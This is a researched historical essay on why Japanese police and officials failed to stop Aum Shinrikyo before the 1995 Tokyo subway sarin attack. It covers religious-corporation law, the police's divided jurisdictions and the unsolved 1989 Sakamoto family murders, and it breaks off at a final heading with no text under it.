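# Why Japanese authorities failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo before the 1995 sarin attack

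## What was Aum Shinrikyo, and who was responsible for policing it?

Aum Shinrikyo, usually translated into English as "Supreme Truth", was a Japanese religious movement led from the 1980s by Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher. Its members killed a lawyer and his family in 1989. In June 1994 they released sarin, a nerve agent that kills in very small amounts, in the city of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995, two days before a planned police search of their premises, they released it on the Tokyo subway.

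Families of Aum recruits had been complaining to the police since 1989, and much of the later argument is over why so little came of their complaints. According to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, several Japanese specialists on Aum blamed their government's "inability or unwillingness" to investigate for leading the group to think itself invincible.

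### Asahara and the growth of the group

Asahara's original name was Chizuo Matsumoto. Born in 1955 to a poor family in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, he was partly blind and grew up in a boarding school for the blind. He moved to Tokyo in 1977, worked as an acupuncturist and sold herbal remedies. He had two minor convictions before he founded any group. According to the trial judgment published by the Courts of Japan, he was fined 15,000 yen in 1976 for beating a man who had left his massage club, and 200,000 yen in 1982 for selling unlicensed medicines.

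Asahara joined Agonshu, a Japanese new religion, but left because he found too little ascetic practice there. In 1984 he started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, a scholarly profile of the movement. He promoted it with books, talks and a photograph that supposedly showed him levitating. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教とは* ("What is Aum Shinrikyo?") links his early success to a fashion for the occult and supernatural powers. He also lectured at university festivals, where he attracted science students in particular by stressing that his doctrine was compatible with science. In July 1987 he renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo.

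Around the same time some followers became renunciants, which meant leaving their families to live under Aum's discipline. In August 1988 Aum opened a commune for them at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji in Yamanashi Prefecture, which became its main site. Life there included fasting, harsh physical exercises and, from that autumn, beatings. Aum ignored local planning laws and quarrelled with its neighbours. When it tried to build a second commune at Namino, a village in Kumamoto, residents organised against it, and the local authorities eventually paid it to leave. By then Aum was a religious corporation, a legal status with tax advantages that the Tokyo government had granted in August 1989.

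Asahara and 24 other senior members then stood in the general election of February 1990 as the Truth Party. All of them lost, and Asahara won about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes. Former members told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that some of his own followers had not voted for him. He blamed the defeat on a conspiracy. Both the Senate staff and the Justice Ministry treat this loss as the turning point towards weapons. It may well explain the scale of what came next, but not the willingness to kill, since members had already murdered four people by the end of 1989.

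In June 1994 Aum declared a government of its own, with twenty-two "ministries" and Asahara as "sacred ruler". The ministries copied those of the Japanese state and, as Hughes (1998) observes in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism*, seem to have fought over jurisdiction as the real ones did. Several "ministers" ran the weapons work, including Hideo Murai (Science and Technology) and Kiyohide Hayakawa (Construction), who handled arms purchases in Russia. The structure also kept each part of Aum from knowing what the others were doing. Many members, including some quite senior ones, apparently did not know how far the weapons programme had gone, so a defector could tell the police a good deal about beatings and extortion but nothing about sarin.

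### The doctrine of poa

Buddhist priests in East Asia commonly perform rites to clear away the bad karma of a dead person's life and help them towards a better rebirth. Asahara taught a version of this practice called *poa*, a word of Tibetan origin. He said an advanced practitioner could guide a dead person's spirit to a higher realm. He performed the rite for dead members and, when members asked, for their dead relatives.

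In the autumn of 1988 a member named Terayuki Majima died during ascetic training that Asahara had ordered, and the leaders hid the death. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped hide it, lost his faith and decided to leave and speak out. In February 1989 members killed Taguchi on Asahara's orders.

Asahara justified killing Taguchi by arguing that only Aum could save the world, so anyone who damaged it would take on terrible karma and spend aeons in hell. Taguchi was about to do this, Asahara reasoned, and killing him first would prevent the sin. In his view, Taguchi would also gain merit and a good rebirth because a spiritually superior being had intervened in his life. Aum called this poa too, and the word became its term for murder.

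Aum's justification for killing defectors could also apply to strangers. The group taught that everyone living in the ordinary material world gathered bad karma and was heading for hell, and by that reasoning killing them was a kindness. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara told senior members in April 1990 that people now piled up evil simply by being alive, and that Aum would therefore "poa", or kill, them. He called this Vajrayana, the name of an established form of Buddhism, which he reinterpreted as a path exempt from ordinary morality.

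Some of the killers seem to have believed it. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor whom Asahara chose to help kill the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, later said he had felt elated at being picked. Belief was probably not their only motive, though. The World Religions and Spirituality Project also describes rivalry among senior disciples, who proposed targets to win Asahara's favour.

### Members and money

Estimates of Aum's size range from about 10,000 members to 60,000, but the figures for Japan alone agree fairly well. *オウム真理教*, a Ministry of Justice feature for the thirtieth anniversary of the subway attack, gives 11,400 for March 1995, made up of about 1,400 renunciants and 10,000 lay members. The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives about 10,000 at the peak, including 1,100 renunciants. Membership was about 3,000 in November 1988, according to a judgment on another member (Courts of Japan,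 2002), so Aum was growing quickly before it had any legal status.

The much larger figure comes from the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who estimated 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with three times as many in Russia as in Japan. If nearly all members lived in those two countries, there were 10,000 to 15,000 in Japan, which matches the Japanese counts. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about the number of Russian members, for which the evidence is poor. Aum claimed about 50,000 members worldwide, but it had reason to exaggerate.

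Aum's wealth is harder to establish. The Senate staff estimated that its assets grew from less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) in 1989 to more than 100 billion yen ($1 billion) by the time of the subway attack. Three years later, Hughes put the peak at around $200 million. Neither shows a calculation, and the Senate staff concealed some of their sources. Aum probably had at least a couple of hundred million dollars, but the billion-dollar figure remains unconfirmed. Even the lower sum was enormous for a group of this size.

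Aum's income is better documented. It owned twenty businesses, including a company with computer shops and restaurants. It charged for initiations and courses and, according to Hughes, made and sold hallucinogenic drugs. It also pressed wealthy lay members to become renunciants and hand over their property. *オウム真理教による一連の凶悪事件と最近の動向*, a police account of Aum's crimes from Japan's Ministry of Justice, links this practice to a series of abductions.

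### The subway attack and its toll

One of those abductions led to the attack. On 28 February 1995 members seized Kiyoshi Kariya, who managed a notary's office in Tokyo and whose wealthy sister had fled from Aum. He died in captivity. The police began to investigate at once, and the press named Aum. Asahara expected large-scale searches and ordered the release of sarin on the subway to disrupt them.

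At about eight in the morning on 20 March, five Aum members released sarin on five trains on the Hibiya, Chiyoda and Marunouchi lines, which meet at Kasumigaseki station in Tokyo's government district. Several ministries and the headquarters of both the Tokyo police and the National Police Agency are within walking distance of the station. Many people at first thought the attack was the start of the final war that Asahara had been prophesying. The Japanese authorities later concluded that it was a diversion, which fits the timing better.

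Published death tolls differ because their authors count different things:

- **Eleven** is the figure in Hughes, who does not explain it.
- **Twelve** is the number in the criminal case. In an appeal judgment on one of the five attackers, the Courts of Japan held him responsible for twelve deaths. The Senate staff also had twelve in 1995.
- **Thirteen** is the Japanese government's count of those the attack killed. The thirteenth death is missing from the criminal case.
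- **Fourteen** includes a victim who died in March 2020, after 25 years of illness from the poisoning. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The subway sarin attack") mentions this death separately. Jiji Press' *地下鉄サリンから27年 遺族ら追悼「若い人に伝えたい」* (2022) adds it to the total, while iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) keeps to thirteen.

The injury figures vary even more. The appeal judgment covers only 14 injured people because prosecutors had amended the charge. *その他の凶悪事件* ("Other serious crimes"), from Japan's Ministry of Justice, explains that prosecutors also limited the case against Asahara to 13 incidents to speed up the trials. They presumably shortened the list of the injured for the same reason. Hughes gives 3,796 injured and the Senate staff 5,500. The Justice Ministry's "more than 5,800" has the clearest basis because it is the number of people whom the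 state had recognised by March 2010 under a law that pays benefits to victims of Aum's crimes. Jiji's "over 6,000" and the "some 6,000" in *Aum Shinrikyō* (2018), a chronology on the website Nippon.com, are probably rounded versions of a similar count.

### The police and the security agencies

No single body was responsible for policing Aum. Each of Japan's prefectures has its own police force, which investigates crimes in its territory. According to Hughes, the National Police Agency (NPA) coordinates these forces, passes down instructions from the prime minister's office, and can direct the regional riot police. The NPA rarely investigates crimes, so the Senate staff's description of it as the equivalent of the FBI is misleading.

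Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) is the strongest of them. It had 3,000 to 5,000 riot police to call on, and Hughes says it could investigate outside its own territory. But he is describing the campaign against radical left-wing groups, so Tokyo detectives were not necessarily free to open an ordinary criminal case in another prefecture.

Aum's crimes were spread across several police jurisdictions. Sakamoto and his family disappeared from Yokohama, which the Kanagawa police covered. Members killed Taguchi at Fujinomiya, in Shizuoka. The Matsumoto attack took place in Nagano, and the commune where Aum made its sarin was in Yamanashi. There were other cases in Kumamoto, Miyazaki, Osaka and Tokyo.

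Detectives needed a judge's warrant to search a property without the occupants' consent. Public prosecutors, who work separately from the police, decide whether anyone stands trial, so detectives normally consult them before acting on a large case.

The security police are the branches of the NPA, the MPD and the prefectural forces that watch groups they regard as a threat to the state. Hughes puts their strength at up to 10,000 and describes them as the politically dominant part of the police. Unlike the ordinary criminal police, they reportedly worked closely together across branches under the MPD's leadership. The authorities therefore mounted something like a national investigation of groups they considered subversive, but left groups they merely suspected of kidnapping to whichever local detectives had received the complaint.

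The Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), part of the Justice Ministry, is separate from the police and had 1,768 staff in 1995. The government created it in 1952 to apply the Subversive Activities Prevention Act, which lets the state dissolve a group that repeatedly uses violence for political ends. The PSIA gathers information but cannot prosecute, and in the early 1990s it still focused mainly on the Communist Party and the radical left.

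### Timeline, 1987 to March 1995

The dates of the main crimes below come from Japan's Ministry of Justice. Most of the other entries come from the World Religions and Spirituality Project and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Where accounts conflict, the table follows the Japanese official record. For example, Hughes puts Asahara's election defeat in 1992 instead of 1990, and the Senate staff list convictions in October 1990 where the Ministry of Justice lists searches and arrests.

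| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1987 | Asahara renames his yoga group Aum Shinrikyo |
| August 1988 | Aum opens its commune at Kamikuishiki, Yamanashi |
| Autumn 1988 | Terayuki Majima dies during ascetic training; Aum's leaders hide the death |
| February 1989 | Members kill Shuji Taguchi at Fujinomiya, Shizuoka |
| August 1989 | The Tokyo government certifies Aum as a religious corporation |
| October 1989 | Critical press articles appear; relatives and former members form a victims' association, with Tsutsumi Sakamoto as its lawyer |
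| 4 November 1989 | Members murder Sakamoto, his wife and their infant son in Yokohama, Kanagawa |
| February 1990 | All 25 Aum candidates lose in the general election |
| April 1990 | Asahara tells senior members that killing outsiders is now Aum's path; work on biological weapons begins around this time |
| October 1990 | Police search Aum premises and arrest members over land-law violations at Namino, Kumamoto |
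| June 1993 | About 100 people complain of fumes from an Aum building in Koto ward, Tokyo |
| September 1993 | Two members plead guilty in Perth, Australia, to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft |
| November 1993 | Work on a sarin plant at Kamikuishiki is under way |
| 30 January 1994 | Members kill a former member |
| 9 May 1994 | Members attack a lawyer for Aum's victims with sarin; he survives |
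| June 1994 | Aum sets up its "ministries" |
| 27 June 1994 | Sarin attack in Matsumoto, Nagano: eight dead (seven in many accounts) and about 140 injured |
| 9 July 1994 | A strong odour spreads near the Kamikuishiki compound; Aum refuses to let the police in |
| About 10 July 1994 | Members kill a fellow member at an Aum facility |
| September 1994 | Miyazaki police accept an inn owner's complaint that Aum robbed him |
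| 2 December 1994 | Members attack a man who helps people leave Aum with VX, another nerve agent; he survives |
| 12 December 1994 | Members kill a company employee with VX in Osaka |
| 4 January 1995 | Members attack Hiroyuki Nagaoka, head of the victims' association, with VX; he survives |
| January 1995 | The media begin to report Aum's possible part in several crimes |
| 28 February 1995 | Members abduct Kiyoshi Kariya in Tokyo; he dies in captivity |
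| 18 March 1995 | Asahara, expecting police searches, orders an attack on Tokyo |
| 20 March 1995 | Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway |
| 22 March 1995 | Police search Aum's premises across Japan |

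## How far did religious-corporation law protect Aum?

Aum was still a religious corporation when police searched its premises on 22 March 1995, and it kept that status until December. Police had also searched its buildings at Namino in 1990. Certification therefore did not make a search unlawful, though many accounts blame certification for the delay. Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult*, a web page that compiles press reports, says the Religious Corporations Act protected Aum by making it hard for the authorities to investigate. The Aum Shinrikyo Report's *Degree of State Santion / Support*, a student project, goes further, saying state protections for religious groups let Aum escape scrutiny altogether.

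There is something in the claim, but it applies to the office that certified Aum much more than to the police.

### The Act in 1989

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act in 1951 and amended it several times before 1989, apparently on points of procedure. *Current Controversies on the Control of Religious Organizations in Japan* (1996), by the law professor Yasuhiro Okudaira, describes a more ambitious attempt. In 1958 the Education Ministry's advisory council recommended changes to certification, but every religious body except the main Shinto association opposed them, and the plan failed. The original text, officially translated as the *Religious Juridical Persons Law* (1951), is therefore a good guide to what officials could do in 1989.

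A religious group applied to the governor of the prefecture where it had its main office for religious-corporation status. Aum's main office was in Tokyo. The Minister of Education dealt only with corporations that had other corporations under them in different prefectures. Tokyo therefore remained responsible for Aum, although the group's main commune was in Yamanashi.

A group applying to become a religious corporation had to submit rules covering its purpose, officers, property and businesses, and show that it had given believers a month's notice of its plans. The governor then checked that the group was a religious organisation, that its rules complied with the law and that it had followed the correct procedure. A religious organisation meant one whose main purposes were to spread religious teachings, hold ceremonies and educate believers. The governor had three months from receiving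 the application to decide, and had to hear the applicant's side before refusing. A group he turned down could appeal to the Minister of Education, and could also sue.

Okudaira concludes that the governor had no discretion and could refuse an application only if he found formal illegalities in the papers. The Act's text seems slightly less restrictive. Article 14 also required him to refuse if he could not tell from the papers whether the group met the requirements, so he could have pressed an applicant whose religious purpose was doubtful. Aum's religious purpose was not in doubt, because it taught a doctrine, held ceremonies and trained believers. The Act also gave him no ground for rejecting a religion because it took too much of its members' money or cut them off from their parents.

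Certification let a group own land and buildings in its own name. The group could also run commercial businesses if these did not conflict with its purposes and the profits went back into religious or charitable work. Private creditors could not normally seize buildings that it had registered for worship. Okudaira points out that the tax advantages came from separate tax laws.

A group without religious-corporation status could still do most of what Aum did. Mullins, in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* (1997), explains that a religious body that loses this status remains free to practise its religion and run businesses, but loses the tax advantages and other special treatment. By the same reasoning, refusing Aum the status in 1989 would have deprived it of money and some prestige, but would not have closed the communes or stopped the recruiting.

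Once a group had its certificate, the governor's office had only a few powers over it:

- It could suspend a commercial business for up to a year, if the business conflicted with the group's purposes or the profits went elsewhere.
- It could withdraw certification if the group turned out not to have been a religious organisation, but only within a year of issuing the certificate. For Aum that meant until late August 1990.
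- It could ask a court to dissolve the corporation.

Officials had no power to question a corporation's officers or demand its accounts. Mullins notes that corporations had to keep most of their records at their own offices but had no duty to send them to anyone. After the subway attack, the Diet required corporations to report to officials and answer their questions, but these duties are modest. Under the current *Religious Corporations Act* (1951), officials need a corporation's consent to enter its facilities and ask questions, and they may not use their power to question for criminal investigation.

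Dissolution was the only severe sanction. A district court could dissolve a corporation that had clearly broken the law and considerably harmed the public welfare, or that had departed considerably from its religious purpose. The governor, a public prosecutor or an interested party could ask for the order, and the court could also act on its own initiative. But Okudaira reports that nobody had invoked these grounds before the case against Aum in 1995. Earlier orders concerned corporations that had become inactive, for example by going more than a year without a representative, which is easy to prove. Serious wrongdoing is much harder to prove, and the governor had no means of collecting the evidence, so in practice he needed the police or prosecutors to establish the crimes first.

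### The certification of August 1989

Aum first applied for certification as a religious corporation in early March 1989, weeks after members had secretly killed Shuji Taguchi. According to Okudaira, who relies on the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, the Tokyo government refused to accept the application because of illegalities in the documents. Aum's followers then demonstrated outside government buildings and accused the governor of hostility towards them. Officials eventually accepted the papers but put off a decision. In early June Aum sued the governor, arguing that he had no grounds for the delay. He certified the group on 29 August (Watanabe 1997, *Reactions to the Aum Affair*).

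The delay was partly a response to complaints from citizens, which Okudaira says the governor took time to consider. Watanabe, a scholar of religion, confirms that complaints reached the Tokyo government. Critics in Aum's early years objected to the isolation of renunciants and the pressure for donations. They also objected that some of the people affected were minors and that Aum advertised some initiations falsely. But Watanabe says the law gave officials no grounds to refuse.

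Officials evidently had doubts and used procedure to gain time. The three-month limit began when the governor received an application, so officials could keep it from starting by refusing to accept the papers. Aum sued about three months after it first tried to apply, possibly because of this limit.

The demonstrations and the lawsuit probably sped up Aum's certification, but Aum would probably have won in court anyway, because the governor had no lawful reason to refuse. Aum went on using the law against its opponents. In January 1995, members brought charges against residents of Kamikuishiki for supposedly releasing sarin near Aum's buildings (Kisala 1995, *Aum Alone in Japan*).

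Stronger public criticism came too late to affect the decision to certify Aum. Within two months of the certification, the weekly magazine *Sunday Mainichi* began a series, "The Insanity of Aum Shinrikyo", that carried accounts from parents who wanted their children back and revealed Asahara's criminal record. The magazine's writers accepted that religious freedom deserved respect. The governor could still have withdrawn the certificate, but only by showing that Aum had not been a religious organisation.

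Certification may have made Aum more dangerous by giving its leaders a legal status to protect. According to Mullins, the legal writer Torii argued that Asahara and his closest associates used violence to stop the authorities from learning things that would make Aum lose that status. Torii was arguing in 1996 that Aum's crimes were not political, and that the Subversive Activities Prevention Act therefore did not apply, so he had a reason to stress this motive. It may explain some attacks on critics and defectors. It is less convincing as an explanation for the killing of Taguchi, who died before Aum was certified, or for the attack on subway passengers.

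### The constitution and the memory of prewar suppression

Article 20 of Japan's 1947 constitution guarantees freedom of religion to everyone. Article 1 of the 1951 Religious Corporations Act requires officials to respect that freedom "in all phases of government", and Article 85 denies ministers, governors and courts any power under the Act to interfere in matters of faith or discipline.

Some lawyers read the constitution more broadly. *Constitutional Issues in the Unification Church Dissolution Case 4*, an article in the online magazine Bitter Winter, argues that Article 20 gives religious groups a right to acquire legal personality. If so, rejecting Aum's application in 1989 would have violated the constitution as well as the Act. However, the article is part of a defence of the Unification Church against dissolution. Any such right also has limits, since the Supreme Court found Aum's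 dissolution constitutional in January 1996.

The postwar rules were a reaction to state control of religion before 1945. The 1889 constitution had promised religious freedom only within the limits of "peace and order" and people's "duties as subjects". Okudaira explains that the government could define these terms by administrative order, without a vote in the Diet. From 1939 a religious body that wanted legal status had to apply for a licence from the Education Ministry, which was supposed to examine its structure, personnel and property in detail. Groups of every size had to reorganise to qualify.

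The Peace Preservation Law of 1925 gave the police harsher powers. According to Mullins, it was originally aimed at communists and radical socialists, and the Special Police turned to religious groups in the 1930s, once they had the left under control. Omoto, a new religion, probably suffered most. Kisala writes that the authorities arrested its members, bulldozed its buildings, desecrated its founder's grave and almost wiped out the group.

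In October 1945, under the Allied occupation, the government abolished the 1939 law and the Peace Preservation Law. For the next six years a religious group could become a corporation simply by registering. The 1951 Act was slightly stricter because it required a governor's certificate, but Okudaira still describes it as a minimal framework for keeping the state out of religion.

This history explains the wording of the Act well, but its influence on detectives in the 1990s is harder to establish. They did have reason to expect accusations of persecution. In November 1990 a citizens' group in Kumamoto denounced the search and arrests at Namino as violations of human rights. After the searches of March 1995, Aum's spokesman Fumihiro Joyu appeared on television almost daily to claim that the group was a victim of religious persecution. The security agencies had another reason to be careful,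 because they looked like successors to the Special Police. Mullins reports that critics compared the PSIA to the Special Police when it turned its attention to Aum after the subway attack.

Other religious bodies were less protective of Aum than officials might have feared. In April 1995 the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun asked twelve of them whether the investigation amounted to persecution. Five declined to comment, and Kisala reports that none of the other seven thought it did, although the Unification Church added "as long as legal procedures have been followed". The poll took place after the subway attack, however, and the same groups might have been more suspicious of a search in 1990 or 1994.

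### Scholars and intellectuals who defended Aum

Some academics defended Aum's civil rights, objecting mainly that Namino and, later, Kamikuishiki had refused to register members as residents, which excluded them from public services and their children from public schools. Tetsuro Ashida of Kumamoto University called this a violation of human rights. Akira Ikeda of Chukyo University, who had studied the suppression of Omoto, called Aum's treatment the worst suppression of a religion since the Second World War. Watanabe found that remark in one of Aum's journals, so it may have lost some context. The academics had a strong case about the children's schooling, at least, but it was irrelevant to whether the police should investigate a kidnapping.

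Others admired Aum as a religion. On 28 September 1991 Asahara appeared in a live late-night television debate on young people and religion. Aum faced Kofuku no Kagaku (Happy Science), a rival new religion, and, in Watanabe's account, seemed to understand Buddhism much better. Ikeda and Hiromi Shimada, another scholar of religion, then spoke favourably of Aum. Magazines and books published Asahara's conversations with the scholar Shin'ichi Nakazawa, the naturalist Hiroshi Aramata and the comedian Beat Takeshi, among others. The critic Takaaki Yoshimoto was also rather favourable about Asahara's writings.

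Aum collected such material in a propaganda volume that also included comments by the Dalai Lama. In April 1995 the Dalai Lama told Japanese reporters that he treated every visitor as a friend, and that this did not mean he approved of Aum's beliefs.

The praise is hard to excuse as ignorance. By the time of the debate, the Sakamoto family had been missing for almost two years, and the journalist Shoko Egawa had published a critical book on Aum based partly on former members' testimony. Vocabulary may have been part of the trouble. As Nobutaka Inoue observed in Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter's *Aum Shinrikyo Investigation* (1995), Japanese scholars had no equivalent of the American concept of a "cult". They called Aum a "new religion" or a "new new religion", which put it in the same category as many harmless groups.

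The scholars who defended Aum probably had little effect on the police. Watanabe stresses that they were a minority and that most of the Japanese public thought the group dangerous. Detectives did not need scholars' approval to investigate a complaint that Aum was holding someone captive. Aum could quote these respected defenders, which presumably helped it recruit. Even so, around the time of the subway attack, members bombed the apartment of a scholar with a reputation for sympathy towards Aum to distract attention from the group.

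### Whether the Act restrained the police

Article 86 of the 1951 Act explicitly provides that nothing in the Act prevents other laws from being applied when a religious organisation acts against the public welfare. The nearest thing to a restriction is Article 84, which requires state bodies that investigate or inspect religious corporations to respect their religious character and customs and not to interfere with freedom of faith. Much of Article 84 concerns taxation. A cautious police officer might have taken it as advice on how to conduct a search, but it gave a judge no reason to refuse a warrant.

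Aum had no special right to keep the police out. When it turned them away from Kamikuishiki in July 1994, they had no warrant, and any householder could have refused them entry.

The March 1995 warrant was based on ordinary evidence in an abduction case. According to Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter, investigators found an Aum official's fingerprints in the rental van that Kiyoshi Kariya's kidnappers had used. More than 2,500 police then began searches centred on 25 Aum facilities.

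Police could also get into an organisation with less evidence than that. Okudaira describes a notorious practice in which officers obtain an arrest or search warrant for a minor, easily proved offence to look for evidence of a serious one. Unlimited use of this practice conflicts with the constitution's rules on warrants, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to set a clear limit. Okudaira thinks the practice was common throughout the 1995 investigation. Kisala describes arrests on charges ranging from traffic violations to murder, which fits this view.

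If senior officers had wanted to look inside Kamikuishiki earlier, one of Aum's many minor offences might have given them an opening, but they would have been taking a legal risk. Watanabe believes that the police very probably violated members' rights even in March 1995, when many people accepted extraordinary measures because they thought the country faced organised terrorism. The courts and the press might have been less forgiving in 1992.

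Lawyers for Aum's victims blame the attitude of the police more than the law. One has argued that officers repeatedly received reports of confined children, wiretapping and demands for money, and investigated almost none of them because Aum was a religion. In his view, Japan needed to enforce its existing laws against religious groups as firmly as against anyone else, not pass new ones.

His account of police inaction deserves weight because he belonged to a group of lawyers who had dealt with Aum for years. But he inferred the police's motive, and some of his own examples suggest other causes. He writes that when relatives of the missing inn owner in Miyazaki pleaded for help in 1994, police and prosecutors failed to act because the man was with his daughter, an Aum member. That sounds more like reluctance to enter a family dispute than deference to religion. He attributes the delay after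 the Matsumoto attack mainly to poor communication among the prefectural police.

Mullins also faults the police, writing that concerns about Aum before the subway attack justified a more serious inquiry. Apologetics Index, a Christian website about cults, reproduces the passage.

The former prosecutor Kainaka, by contrast, emphasised the difficulty of getting evidence. He led investigations of Aum as deputy chief prosecutor in Tokyo between 1994 and 1996 and later sat on the Supreme Court. In an article that Facts and Details reproduces, he argued that the authorities might have arrested Asahara and other senior members much earlier, and prevented their later crimes, if Japan had had plea bargaining or immunity from prosecution for witnesses.

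This is plausible, because few members knew about the weapons programme and most of those who did had taken part in crimes themselves. But prosecutors can only bargain with people the police have already identified as suspects or witnesses, so the lack of such deals does not explain why the police opened so few cases.

It is hard to tell whether police held back because they were nervous about religion or because they lacked evidence. Officers afraid of seeming to persecute a religion would act only on clear evidence of an ordinary crime, and so would officers who were simply careful about warrants. The searches of 1990 and 1995 are consistent with either explanation.

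The disappearance of the Sakamoto family is a better test. Kisala notes that an Aum badge was found in their home, but that police lacked the evidence to arrest anyone. A search normally requires less evidence than an arrest, so it matters whether detectives would have treated the badge differently if it had belonged to a criminal gang.

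## Why was the Sakamoto family's murder not solved in 1989?

An Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat was one of several clues linking the group to the family's disappearance. Tsutsumi Sakamoto's colleagues knew he had been arguing with Aum and suspected it from the start. In February 1990 the Kanagawa police received a map showing where the killers had buried his son. Five years later they still had not arrested anyone for the crime.

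### Sakamoto's dispute with Aum

Sakamoto was 33 and in his third year as a lawyer at the Yokohama Law Office. Much of the following account of the investigation comes from an interview with his colleague Kageyama in the Yokohama Bar Association's *人権かながわ* ("Human Rights Kanagawa", 2012). Kageyama ran the lawyers' campaign to find the family and dealt with the detectives for years, but he was hardly neutral about them, and he was recalling events from more than two decades earlier.

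Sakamoto's main interest was children's rights, and he had helped set up the local bar association's advice service for children. Around May 1989 the journalist Shoko Egawa, who had learned that minors were leaving home to become renunciants, introduced him to one of the families. Sakamoto treated the case as a dispute between parents and children, and around August he got Aum to let a young renunciant meet their parents. According to Kageyama, neither Sakamoto nor Egawa thought Aum was dangerous that summer. Sakamoto believed that people who disagreed could come to understand each other if they talked for long enough.

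By the autumn the parents were organising, and Sakamoto was planning a telephone hotline for them and preparing legal action against Aum. In October he asked Taro Takimoto, a more experienced lawyer, to join him. Takimoto told the Yokohama Bar Association that he refused because he did not want to take on a religion, a reluctance the police shared. He changed his mind after Sakamoto vanished, and Aum members attacked him with sarin in May 1994.

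Asahara was also worried about the press. *Sunday Mainichi* had begun its critical series, and he twice ordered Kazuaki Okazaki, a senior member, to scout the offices of the newspaper company that published it, according to The Japan Times' *Cultist playing down role, defense says* (1997).

In the same month, the Tokyo broadcaster TBS recorded an interview with Sakamoto about Aum. Staff showed the tape to Aum officials without telling him. The officials pressed TBS to cancel the programme, and it never aired. Shortly before the murders, Aum members also came to Sakamoto's office and had a furious argument with him. One of those shouting was Kiyohide Hayakawa, later Aum's "construction minister".

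It is hard to say how much the tape contributed to the decision to kill him. Aum already knew that Sakamoto represented the parents, and the planned lawsuit threatened its income whether or not he appeared on television. The tape may have added urgency by showing Aum's leaders what he planned to tell the public.

TBS's actions became public only in the spring of 1996, and its president resigned that April. If its staff had gone to the police in November 1989, detectives would have learned that Aum had been trying to suppress Sakamoto's criticisms only days before he disappeared. They would also have had the names of Aum officials to ask about, because someone at TBS had met the officials who came to watch the tape.

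### The murders

Okazaki, one of the six killers, confessed in 1995 and became a prosecution witness against Asahara. He testified that Asahara called six members to his room at Aum's complex in Shizuoka early on 3 November 1989 and ordered them to kill Sakamoto, according to The Japan Times' *Defense team attacks follower's testimony* (1997). The first plan was to knock Sakamoto down in the street on his way home from work that day and inject him. But 3 November was a public holiday, and he had stayed at home with his family. The group went to his flat during the night, found the door unlocked and killed all three family members.

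Asahara's lawyers attacked Okazaki's account. They read out other members' interrogation records, which differed from his testimony, and accused him of playing down his own part, which he had reason to do. According to The Japan Times' *Counsel takes aim at Okazaki testimony* (1997), he insisted that he had expected only to find out where Sakamoto lived and to go along as a driver. Asahara denied involvement, but the courts found that he had ordered the murders.

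Sources differ on the date. The Yokohama Bar Association dates the murders to the night of 3 to 4 November, consistent with the Ministry of Justice's date of 4 November, while other accounts give the early hours of 5 November. The night of 3 to 4 November fits Okazaki's testimony best, because the killers went to the flat after their plan for the evening of 3 November, a public holiday, had failed. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review on Nippon.com, puts the disappearance in October, which is probably a mistake.

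The killers took the bodies with them. They buried Sakamoto in Niigata, his wife Satoko in Toyama and their fourteen-month-old son, Tatsuhiko, in Nagano. They used three prefectures in the hope that police who found one body would not connect it with the others. They also burned the family's bedding and threw their tools into the sea.

### Why the police treated it as a disappearance

Sakamoto's colleagues could not reach him after the holiday. When he missed an important court hearing, they went to his flat and began to fear that somebody had attacked the family because of one of his cases. They could think of only one that might have made him a target. On 15 November the Kanagawa police made the investigation public.

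Without bodies, detectives could not show that anyone was dead. Sakamoto's colleagues hoped that the family was alive. On 21 November they met at the bar association and founded a national group "to save" the family, with Kageyama as secretary-general. They expected to need the group only until the end of the year. It stayed separate from the lawyers who acted for Aum's victims because its members suspected Aum but could not prove anything.

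The flat showed signs of a struggle, which should have ruled out a voluntary departure, but the police kept its condition secret. Kageyama explains that they wanted to be able to test a future confession. A confession is much stronger evidence if it includes details that only the culprit could know, and publishing those details would have made the test impossible.

Keeping details of the case secret was a normal precaution, but it did harm here. Inaccurate reports circulated that there had been no struggle, and some people concluded that the Sakamotos had left by choice. Early in 1990 the lawyers argued for correcting these reports, but the police strongly objected. Secret details are useful only once detectives have a suspect, and in the meantime the secrecy made the public less likely to look for one.

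Aum claimed that someone had planted the badge to frame it. Detectives could not immediately dismiss this, since Aum had many enemies by then and a badge is easy to leave behind. But the badge, together with the argument at the office, gave them good reason to question the people who had been there.

Kageyama says the police were very slow at first and started by looking everywhere except at the most likely suspects. He thinks they could not imagine a religious group committing such a crime, and that they found a religion hard to approach. His best example is Hayakawa, who was an obvious person to watch because he had been shouting at Sakamoto's office just before the family vanished. Soon after the murders, Hayakawa travelled to Germany to have his fingerprints removed, and the police did not notice.

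Kageyama had the benefit of hindsight, since he knew in 2012 that Hayakawa was one of the killers. Even so, finding out who last quarrelled with a missing man is routine police work. Detectives could have asked Hayakawa, without a warrant, where he was on the night of 3 November, and the Religious Corporations Act did not prevent them. This part of the failure seems to have come more from how they saw Aum than from any legal obstacle.

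The police did change their view, though. Within a few months they had searched for a grave after receiving an anonymous letter, and by September 1990 they were questioning one of the killers. A lawyer for Aum's victims later wrote that the police had neglected to investigate Aum's involvement, but that is too strong as a description of the whole period.

### Okazaki's map

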